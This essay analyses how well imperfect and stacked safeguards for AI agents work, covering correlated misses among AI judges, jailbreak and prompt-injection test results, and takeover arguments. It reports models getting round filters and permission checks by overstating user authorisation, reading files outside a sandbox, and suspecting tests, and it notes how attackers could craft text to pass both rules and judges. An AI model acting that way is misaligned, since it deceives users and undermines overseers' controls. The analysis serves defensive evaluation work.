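An attacker can also target many victims, for example by sending one malicious email to thousands of inboxes. With 10,000 inboxes and a success rate of 0.1%, at least one agent will almost certainly obey, but the expected number is ten. At a success rate of 1%, it would be a hundred. Counting only whether any attack succeeded would hide that difference of ninety victims. The number may vary a lot from one email to the next, since an email that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many.

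### Attackers who can go elsewhere

A blocked attacker may give up or may find another way in. The reduction that counts is therefore smaller than the reduction an engineer sees in the logs:

net reduction = share blocked × (1 − share of those blocked who succeed by another route)

Suppose the wholesaler's judge blocks 83% of fraudulent instructions sent by email, but 40% of the blocked fraudsters then succeed by phoning the accounts department. Fraud falls by about 50%, although the judge's records would still show that it blocked 83% of the instructions.

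A safeguard against accidents does not usually face attempts to get around it, but an agent trying to finish its task sometimes looks for another way. Anthropic internally monitored outputs from Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of those outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

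*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines substitution where safeguards are weakest, in models released with open weights. Anyone can download the weights, and a skilled user can then remove the refusal training. Commey considers two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can remove the safeguards and can also get a comparable model by theft, copying or from a foreign developer. Opportunists do neither, and the safeguards deter some of them.

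Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. After t years without a release, a group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt), and release helps it only if it does. With Commey's illustrative rates, the chance of still lacking one after a year is about 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. For opportunists, whose λ is close to zero, it is nearly 100%. Withholding the model therefore hinders the least capable attackers most.

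Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be worth including for the same reason. In a simplified version of the model, they are worthwhile if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they obstruct and the other benefits lost, after an adjustment for one-off losses. In Commey's baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and hinder 13% of defensive work. If each unit of defensive work prevents one unit of harm, the safeguards avert misuse worth 0.38 a year in the model's units and cause losses of about 0.26. With half as much opportunistic misuse to deter, the same safeguards would do slightly more harm than good, even after crediting them with a smaller one-off loss.

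In a fuller version, Commey compared four policies at 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. The model is also not evidence of how real attackers behave, because it assumes both the expert's ability to remove safeguards and the opportunist's reluctance. It does show that measuring an average miss rate is not enough, because the few attackers who get through may be the only ones who could cause a disaster.

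Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Restricting another copy doesn't limit the state, and may deprive defenders of a tool they could have used against it. The restriction is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by other people, or enough lasting harm, to outweigh the loss to defenders.

### Risk compensation and false assurance

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars would lead people to drive more aggressively. He had studied the safety standards that the US government introduced in the late 1960s for features such as seat belts, and concluded that they had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on whether drugs that prevent HIV encourage riskier sex, notes that later work showed Peltzman's results to be wrong. His idea survived as risk compensation, the theory that people have a level of risk they are willing to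 accept and respond to added safety by taking more risks until they return to that level. According to *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, some people similarly feared early in the pandemic that masks would give wearers a false sense of security.

People would have to take many more risks to cancel the benefit of a good safeguard. If a safeguard removes a share r of the harm from each dangerous event, there must be 1 / (1 − r) times as many events for total harm to return to its original level. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* cites a US government estimate that seat-belt laws reduce the risk of death by 45%. To cancel that reduction, belted drivers would have to get into 82% more potentially fatal crashes. For a judge that stops 83% of harmful actions, attempts at such actions would have to increase nearly sixfold.

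Researchers have studied the behaviour itself most closely in cyclists. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in laboratory tasks in which a helmet offered no protection. This is evidence that protective equipment can affect people who are not thinking about protection, but the experiment did not test participants while they were cycling.

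Studies of actual riding give the theory less support. Walker had earlier reported that drivers pass closer to a cyclist who wears a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data and found no link between helmets and close passes. It also notes that Walker was the only cyclist in the study. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reports mixed results: one study found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, another found that men rode faster with them but women did not, and a third found that motorcyclists compensated for helmets by speeding. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour. It also notes that people who choose to wear helmets often ride more safely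 anyway, which would make helmets seem more effective than they are.

So some people seem to compensate a little on the roads, but few studies suggest that they compensate fully. An office may differ, because a manager can multiply an agent's work by changing one setting, while a driver can't easily drive six times as much. Anthropic's comparison of real coding sessions is somewhat reassuring, because seriously harmful actions were less common with the AI judge than with manual approval. Those figures already reflect any extra risks that users took within the sessions because they trusted the judge.

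Developers can compensate much more than users, because whether they release a system at all often depends on the safeguard. Suppose the wholesaler would never have given an unguarded agent access to its database. Without the judge, the agent would have caused no harm there. With the judge, the company deploys the agent, and 17 harmful actions a month get through. Deploying it may still be sensible, since the company gets the agent's work in return. But the company has accepted more harm than before, even though a test of the agent with and without the judge would suggest that the judge reduces harm.

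The most capable public models raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could cause serious damage without safeguards. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass requests on some topics to the older Opus 4.8, and gave only a small group the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise says that safeguards made general release possible. A review of the first system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that the public's alternative to Fable was Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos. To learn whether the release increased the risk of misuse, one would have to compare the guarded Fable with Opus, because Anthropic would never have released Fable without safeguards.

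Once a model is on sale, false alarms give its developer a reason to loosen the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the change helps legitimate users without reducing safety, but if the filters also miss more harmful requests, the company has traded some safety for convenience.

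False assurance occurs when people believe a safeguard is better than it is. Unlike risk compensation, it doesn't require them to knowingly accept more risk. Test results can create this belief, and Anthropic itself warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, similarly accuses Anthropic of quietly reporting a decline in safety under a reassuring headline.

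The system card partly supports this. In it, Anthropic introduced the Mythos models as its most resilient against prompt injection. In the browser test, however, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards, compared with 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The safeguards then in use reduced these rates to 6.5% and 2.0%, and with an updated set no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic published these figures itself, so readers would have come away overconfident only if they read the summary without the tables. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

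### Recoverable harm and irreversible catastrophe

When harms are frequent and recoverable, reducing how often they happen is clearly useful. If the wholesaler's agent misfiles 17 invoices a month instead of 100, staff have 83 fewer to find and correct. They also learn from the 17 and can change the rules so that there are fewer the next month.

After even one irreversible catastrophe, people can't repair the damage or learn from the failure. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, a safeguard that halves it lowers the chance over a century from 63% to 39%. That is a large improvement, but few people would call a 39% chance of losing everything safe. The expected wait doubles from 100 years to 200, but if the annual chance stays constant, the catastrophe still happens eventually.

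Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that imperfect methods will not suffice against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They say nobody can check what goals such a system has acquired, because developers train it rather than design it piece by piece. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to evade human control and could do so in ways people have not thought of. Developers can test their safeguards only on systems too weak to defeat them, but the safeguards must then hold against a system that is strong enough. Engineers in other fields improve their designs after each crash, but nobody would survive the first real failure here to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to developing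 superintelligence.

This case can accept that a 39% risk is better than a 63% risk. It mainly disputes that the safeguard would halve the risk on each try, because the formula for repeated tries means little against an opponent who, as Tegmark warns, can search for the try that works. It also raises the problem of compensation in its most serious form. If a good record with weak systems persuades developers to build strong ones, safeguards that worked well on the weak systems will have helped cause the catastrophe.

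Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. For both, it rates catastrophic harm arising inside the company as likely to be mitigated if the system's bad behaviour is either known or limited to certain contexts. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" if a system has undiscovered bad goals that affect everything it does, which is close to the situation Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In that case, Anthropic relies mainly on a different claim, that its current models are very unlikely to have such goals.

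### Time, warnings and resilience

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that imperfect safeguards give researchers time to develop a reliable method. If that takes ten years, a safeguard that reduces the annual risk from 2% to 1% cuts the risk over the whole period from 18% to 10%. The reply depends on someone using the time well. In Commey's model of a head start for defenders, defenders finish their work at a rate of μ per year, and adversaries obtain the dangerous capability at a rate of λ. Defenders finish first with probability μ / (μ + λ), however long the release is delayed. That probability is 72% with Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, but 11% with rates of 0.5 and 4. If the reliable method advances no faster than the systems it must control, delay alone achieves little.

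Safeguards may also reveal problems before they become disastrous. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also discovered that some training exercises had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing passwords, and removed them from future training. But some problems were found late or by outsiders. Anthropic reports that an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same flaw.

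A warning is useful only if it comes before the harm. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's tests of whether the model could help to create biological threats, and notes that each model does moderately better than the last. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump at some point, when someone works out how to overcome the models' remaining failings, and is not convinced that the tests will catch it in advance. Test results may also be harder to interpret for newer models. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

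A third reply focuses less on the AI system and more on the society around it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding dangerous capabilities and controlling how developers build and release them, and proposed that society also adapt to the capabilities that spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals, is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected.

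For the wholesaler, resilience would mean a backup that the agent cannot reach. The backup does not lower the judge's miss rate, but it reduces the loss of the customer database from a permanent disaster to an afternoon's disruption. More generally, the aim is to make as many harms as possible recoverable, because a partial safeguard clearly helps with harms of that kind.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how quickly a failure could become irreversible. In their view, people and organisations change slowly, which limits how fast any AI system can transform society. They say that AI company leaders overlook these limits, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slower progress in AI. If a dangerous system must work through banks, laboratories and supply chains that people control, people will have many chances to notice and respond. If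 it can bypass them or act before anyone understands what is happening, resilience built for slower threats will not help.

Evidence on the pace of change is mixed. In a first test by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written on open-ended questions. But Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Neither finding establishes how a system much more capable than today's would behave. With the systems companies now deploy, people can still respond after most failures, so the argument for partial safeguards is strong.

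### When a partial safeguard is useless or harmful

The first three premises fit into one calculation. Let b be the share of harmful attempts that the safeguard blocks, s the share of blocked attempts that succeed by another route, and E the factor by which people increase the number of attempts because the safeguard is there. Then, if the attempts are equally harmful on average:

harm with the safeguard ÷ harm without it = E × (1 − b × (1 − s))

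With b at 83% and s at 40%, the ratio is 0.5 when E is 1. If the company then gives the agent twice as much exposed work, the ratio returns to 1, so the company gets more work done but suffers as much harm as it would have without the judge. If it increases the exposed work further, it suffers more harm than it would have without the judge.

A safeguard is useless against an attacker who can make unlimited attempts with little effort and without being noticed, and who needs to succeed only once. It is also useless if everyone capable of serious harm can remove it or already has a substitute for what it protects. Sometimes a safeguard adds little because few attacks succeed without it. When Fable 5.1 operated a screen, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded without the prompt injection filter, and two of 2,800 succeeded with it.

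Some safeguards do harm by opening a new weakness. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the filter against cybersecurity misuse redirected requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of those that received a valid response. Prompt injections succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. The filter selected which requests to redirect, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but Anthropic attributes almost all of Fable 5.1's poor result to the redirection. On the mixed tasks, redirecting requests made no measurable difference. Testing the filter only against misuse would not have revealed the weakness to prompt injection.

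Other safeguards obstruct defenders more than attackers, as in Commey's case of the state that already has its own model. A safeguard can also do harm by working well for a long time. If the judge catches almost every small error, the wholesaler's staff may stop checking the backups, and the first large error it misses will do far more damage than it would have when small errors kept everyone alert. The company can reduce this danger by investigating each blocked action as a near miss, and by restoring the database from its backup now and then to check that the backup works.

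## How much does each added layer help?

Suppose the wholesaler's AI judge missed 10% of harmful actions, and the company added a second layer that also missed 10%. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 10% of the harmful actions the first missed, so together they miss 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this to ten layers. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, whereas a single layer that is ten times as reliable fails once in a hundred. But if the ten layers always fail on the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%, the same as for one layer.

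The picture of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese comes from James Reason of the University of Manchester, who used it to explain accidents. Randomly placed holes seldom line up, but holes line up much more often if something puts them in the same place in several slices.

### The formula for two layers

If two layers examine the same cases, the share of harmful cases that both miss is exactly:

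joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their records on the same harmful cases, with a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. If the layers are independent, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to multiplying the miss rates. ρ is positive when the layers tend to miss the same cases, which is called correlated failure, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

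For two layers that each miss 10% of cases, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.1, weak by most standards, nearly doubles the rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Correlations are harder to interpret when one layer is much better than the other. If one misses 1% and the other 10%, ρ cannot exceed 0.30. At that seemingly moderate value, the weaker layer misses every case the better one misses, so it adds nothing.

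### A rule list and four AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards like the wholesaler's miss the same actions. It tested five layers on 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a list of 174 rules, each searching an action's text for a fixed pattern. The other four were AI judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models) that read the same text and gave a verdict.

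One Claude judge missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. The rule list missed 13.4%. Independence predicts that the two would jointly miss 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%, because the rules caught 52 of the judge's 59 misses. Another Claude judge also missed 59 actions. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1% for the two judges, but the actual rate was 5.2%, because the other judge caught only 30 of those 59. Working the formula backwards from the unrounded rates gives their correlation:

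ρ = (0.0518 − 0.0111) / 0.0943 ≈ 0.43

For the rule list and the judge, the same calculation gives a value close to zero.

Yang turns these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of p₁p₂. The two Claude judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers (ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054), while the rule list and the judge are equivalent to 2.1. Chance could easily produce a figure slightly above two. Every pair of judges came to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and every pairing of the rules with a judge came to between 1.8 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers.

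The score can mislead when the layers differ greatly in accuracy. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions. Pairing it with a judge would give a score above 1.8 even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed, so Yang reports the lowest possible score beside each result.

### Accuracy alone is a poor guide

Companies usually report how accurate a safeguard is by itself. To test whether this predicts what the safeguard adds, Yang took each possible trio of judges and counted how many of the trio's misses a further layer caught. The rule list caught between 17 and 28 of each trio's misses, while a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13, even though the two had similar miss rates on their own. The rules missed 13.9% of harmful actions and a typical fourth judge missed 13.3%, if sending an action to a human does not count as stopping it.

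Improving the rule list also didn't help in this setting. Extra rules for cloud services cut the list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every trio of judges already caught the additional cases. Despite its poor accuracy, the crude blocklist caught two or three of each trio's misses. A buyer comparing the products by accuracy would have bought the cloud rules and rejected the blocklist.

The results also depended on how Yang scored a judge's decision to send an action to a human, rather than allow it, allow it with a warning or block it. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, far more than the other layers did. If these count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of harmful actions and was the most accurate judge, but if they count as misses, its miss rate was an ordinary 9.8%.

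By Yang's count, the choice reversed five conclusions. GPT-5.5 lost its lead in accuracy, and its unusually low correlation with the other judges rose to match theirs. As a fourth judge, it caught 13 extra actions instead of 21. The apparent benefit of mixing judges from different companies halved. On one set of actions, stacks with the rule list clearly beat stacks of judges in all 12 comparisons instead of six. Some of these are changes of degree more than reversals, but counting human review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better every time.

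Sending an action to an employee is close to a catch if the employee reviews it carefully before it runs, but closer to a miss if the employee approves it without careful review, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study did.

The evidence that rules and judges miss harmful actions nearly independently has several limits. The rules' developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after failures on another. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions on those two collections, but 53% on the third, which covers cloud services and other matters outside the standard rules. Even if two layers fail independently, a layer that misses half of harmful actions will also miss about half of those its partner misses. On a further collection from another team, every layer missed most of the harmful cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges'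 was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Seven joint misses are also too few to prove independence, and Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation.

Nobody in this study tried to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could word an action so that none of them matched, and write the same text to persuade the judge. The joint miss rate of 1.3% is therefore an estimate for a fixed mix of cases, and would not apply to an attacker who searches for cases that both layers miss.

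### More judges, or judges from other companies

A company might hope to overcome the overlap by adding more judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges decide which of two answers was better and compared their errors. The judges came from five open-weight models, each with two styles of instruction. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is:

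effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This gives an effective number of about 3.5 for the ten judges. If the average correlation stays the same, the effective number will stay below five no matter how many judges the company adds.

Better judges shared more of their errors. On one test set, Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, but it found higher correlation among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between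 language models and another kind of AI judge.

Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority votes of the three strongest judges were still right more often than those of the mixed panel of 11 (93.3% versus 91.5%), so independence is valuable only if the extra judges are also right often enough.

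These judges voted on the quality of answers, which is easier to analyse than a chain of layers that can each block an action. Still, the study weakens a common argument for buying a second judge from a different company. That company's model may have learned from much of the same public text and may miss the same errors.

### Why programs written apart fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

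Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same requirements. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Of the 27, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that made no errors. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

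The students had not copied from one another. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, not just when it is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made mistakes that caused shared failures, so separating the teams by distance and teacher had not prevented them.

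One explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, in which each case has its own chance of defeating each program:

joint failure rate = average for one × average for the other + covariance of the two chances

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 80% of harmful actions are easy, and each of two judges misses 2.5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each judge misses 40% of those. Each judge then misses 10% overall. Even if the judges err independently within each group, 3.25% of harmful actions get past both, more than three times the 1% you get by multiplying their overall miss rates. This can happen even if neither judge copied the other and they share no training data.

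In Yang's test, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. The rest might come from similar training, or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program. They concluded only that N-version programming may help less than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Some supporters of the method attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

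*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting combinations produced a program that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most faults came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

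Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The gain came from overruling one bad program. In Ron and colleagues' figures, the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, because two members that made it would outvote the third.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming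 language or the wording of the instructions.

### Common causes in engineering

Engineers who design backup pumps and power supplies allow for shared failures. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the usual method, Fleming's beta factor, which is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems. The method divides each component's failures into independent failures and common-cause failures, which disable all the duplicates at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of failures that are common-cause. It is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed duplicate equipment, and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance.

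For two layers with the same miss rate p, a rough version of the calculation is:

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With a β of 10%, two layers that each miss 10% jointly miss about 1.8%, almost twice the 1% expected if they were independent. Two layers that each miss 0.1% jointly miss about one case in 10,000, compared with one in a million if they were independent. As the layers improve, the common cause accounts for a larger share of the joint misses, and a company gains less by improving each layer separately. Explaining the joint misses of Yang's two Claude judges would require a β of about 46%, well above what engineers expect of good duplicate equipment.

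Engineers often have to choose β before they have seen enough failures to measure it. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital controls in nuclear power plants. Engineers grade the system on eight factors, and the total gives a β between 0.1% and 30%. The choice of β is still a judgement, but the method makes the assumption explicit. A company that simply multiplies the miss rates of its AI safeguards has assumed a β of zero.

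### Seven safeguards under attack

The studies so far used cases that nobody had designed to defeat the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used automated attacks that search for wording to which a model will respond. They protected two small open models from 2023 with seven safeguards:

- a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe
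- two filters that look for unusual text
- two probes that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that submits several slightly altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people call diversity. The first measures whether an attacker can get the same harmful answers past two safeguards by tailoring the attack to each. The second measures whether both safeguards miss the same message, which is what the two-layer formula describes. The third measures how often an attack defeats the full stack. A high or low value for one does not determine the others.

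To measure overlap in the harmful answers, the researchers recorded which of 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard. Because the attack relies partly on chance, they also ran it several times on the less resistant model with no safeguard, as a benchmark. The successes in two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards was measurably above that level. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so those safeguards were not measurably more diverse than two runs of the same attack. The pairs with the guard model had much lower correlations, but only because it blocked nearly everything, which left few failures to compare.

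Again, differences in how difficult the requests were explained much of the overlap. Some harmful requests succeeded more easily than others against the bare model, and controlling for this removed 71% of the correlation among the 15 pairs.

On identical messages, some pairs of safeguards appeared to fail together perfectly because they did almost nothing. Of 800 attack messages, two safeguards blocked none, one blocked 7 and one blocked 30, while the guard model blocked 786. Two safeguards that let everything through agree on every case, but it is more useful to describe them as ineffective than as sharing a blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same messages as a comparison.

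In attacks on the whole stack, all seven safeguards together let 2% through and the guard model alone let 3% through, a difference too small to show that the other six helped. Without the guard model, the remaining six let 57% through, compared with 74% for the unprotected model and 65% for the best of the six alone. Separate tests of the six had suggested 47%. Each layer can change what the next one receives, so combining separate results may give the wrong answer even when the formula is correct. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member.

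The layers also made the system far less useful. The stack refuses a request if any layer blocks it, so false alarms accumulate. If two layers each block 5% of harmless requests, together they block 9.75% if their errors are independent and 5% if they block the same ones. Overlapping errors therefore mean fewer false alarms, but they also let more harmful requests past every layer. When the safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to interactions involving the two safeguards that change how the model produces its answer, both with each other and with the rest. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack answered two.

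These percentages are a poor guide to current products, because the models were weak and nobody had tuned the stack for everyday use. The guard model's success also depended on the attack. A different attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, got past it 19% of the time instead of 3%. A company therefore cannot measure the strength or correlation of its layers once and assume the figures will hold against every attacker.

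### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai apply the argument to methods for training AI systems to have safe goals. They check seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. These include a sudden jump in ability, early deception (a model learning to act as if it shared its developers' goals), collusion between AI systems, and dangerous behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

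Three of the methods are easy to add to current models: having people rate a model's answers, having an AI system rate them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, the last two share six of the seven weaknesses, and human ratings share five of those six. All three methods adjust the same kind of model in similar ways and need a judge that can recognise a good answer. If a model learned to deceive its judges, all three might fail, even when used together.

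Some combinations look better in theory. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This may expose deception, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It does not depend on a debate, but a model that becomes deceptive early might evade it. Together the two methods cover every condition on the list except dangerous behaviour in new situations, which is a weakness of six of the seven methods. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to prioritise methods that fail in different ways, even if those methods are less reliable than the alternatives.

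Arithmetic supports that advice. If one layer misses 10% of cases and a second also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.43 between their misses, both miss 4.9% of cases. If the second layer instead misses 30% but is independent of the first, both miss only 3%. It is harder to know which methods are independent. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reasoned from descriptions of the methods rather than measuring failures. Two methods may share a listed weakness that rarely matters for one of them. Nobody has yet combined debate with a leading model, so its place in the table rests largely on theory.

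### Choosing a layer that fails differently

Ghanem lists what two AI systems may share: training data, an ancestor model, training methods, and the tools and instructions around them. Two checks may also work in the same way or compare the system with the same standard. Buying a system from another company changes some of these but often leaves the training data largely the same. A rule in ordinary code works differently because it doesn't interpret text as a language model does. A proved gate also works differently, for the actions its proof covers. But if the rule and the gate both enforce a written policy that doesn't mention blanking out customer records, both will let the agent do it.

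A human reviewer may not be independent either, because an employee who sees the judge's verdict first may accept it. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own opinion before they see the machine's. The wholesaler could also choose a layer that acts at another point, such as a daily limit on deletions or a backup outside the agent's reach. A limit doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a particular deletion is harmful, so it still works if a lie fools both the judge and the employee.

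The company can check its choice by dividing the observed joint miss rate by the rate expected if the layers missed independently. This ratio is 0.9 for Yang's rule list and judge, and 4.7 for the two Claude judges. The company needs to repeat the check when a layer changes, and a supplier may change one without notice. In Yang's study, requests for one Claude model went to a different version in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the switch was visible only in the log of which model had answered.

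A correlated layer may still be worth having. The reduction in the miss rate from adding a second layer is:

reduction = p₁ × (1 − share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses)

A second layer adds some protection whenever it catches anything that the first lets through. The wholesaler's judge misses 17 harmful actions a month. A second judge that overlapped with it as much as Yang's two Claude judges did with each other would catch about nine of them, compared with 15 for an independent judge of the same accuracy. At $500 for each harmful action, the overlapping judge would still save the company more than $4,000 a month, before the cost of running it and of the extra harmless actions it blocks. A layer like the cloud rules in Yang's test, which caught nothing that the existing layer missed, would save nothing.

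## What can be learned from a small number of tests?

Yang compared safeguards on 560 harmful actions. The wholesaler may have only 40 recorded incidents, and it would have to wait for more harm to collect more. Professional evaluators often work with little evidence too, because developers give them little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology, had four business days with an OpenAI model before its release. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent assessment often needs at least 20.

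A few dozen tests can rule out a very bad safeguard and sometimes show that a change is an improvement, but they cannot show that failures are extremely rare.

### No failures in n tests

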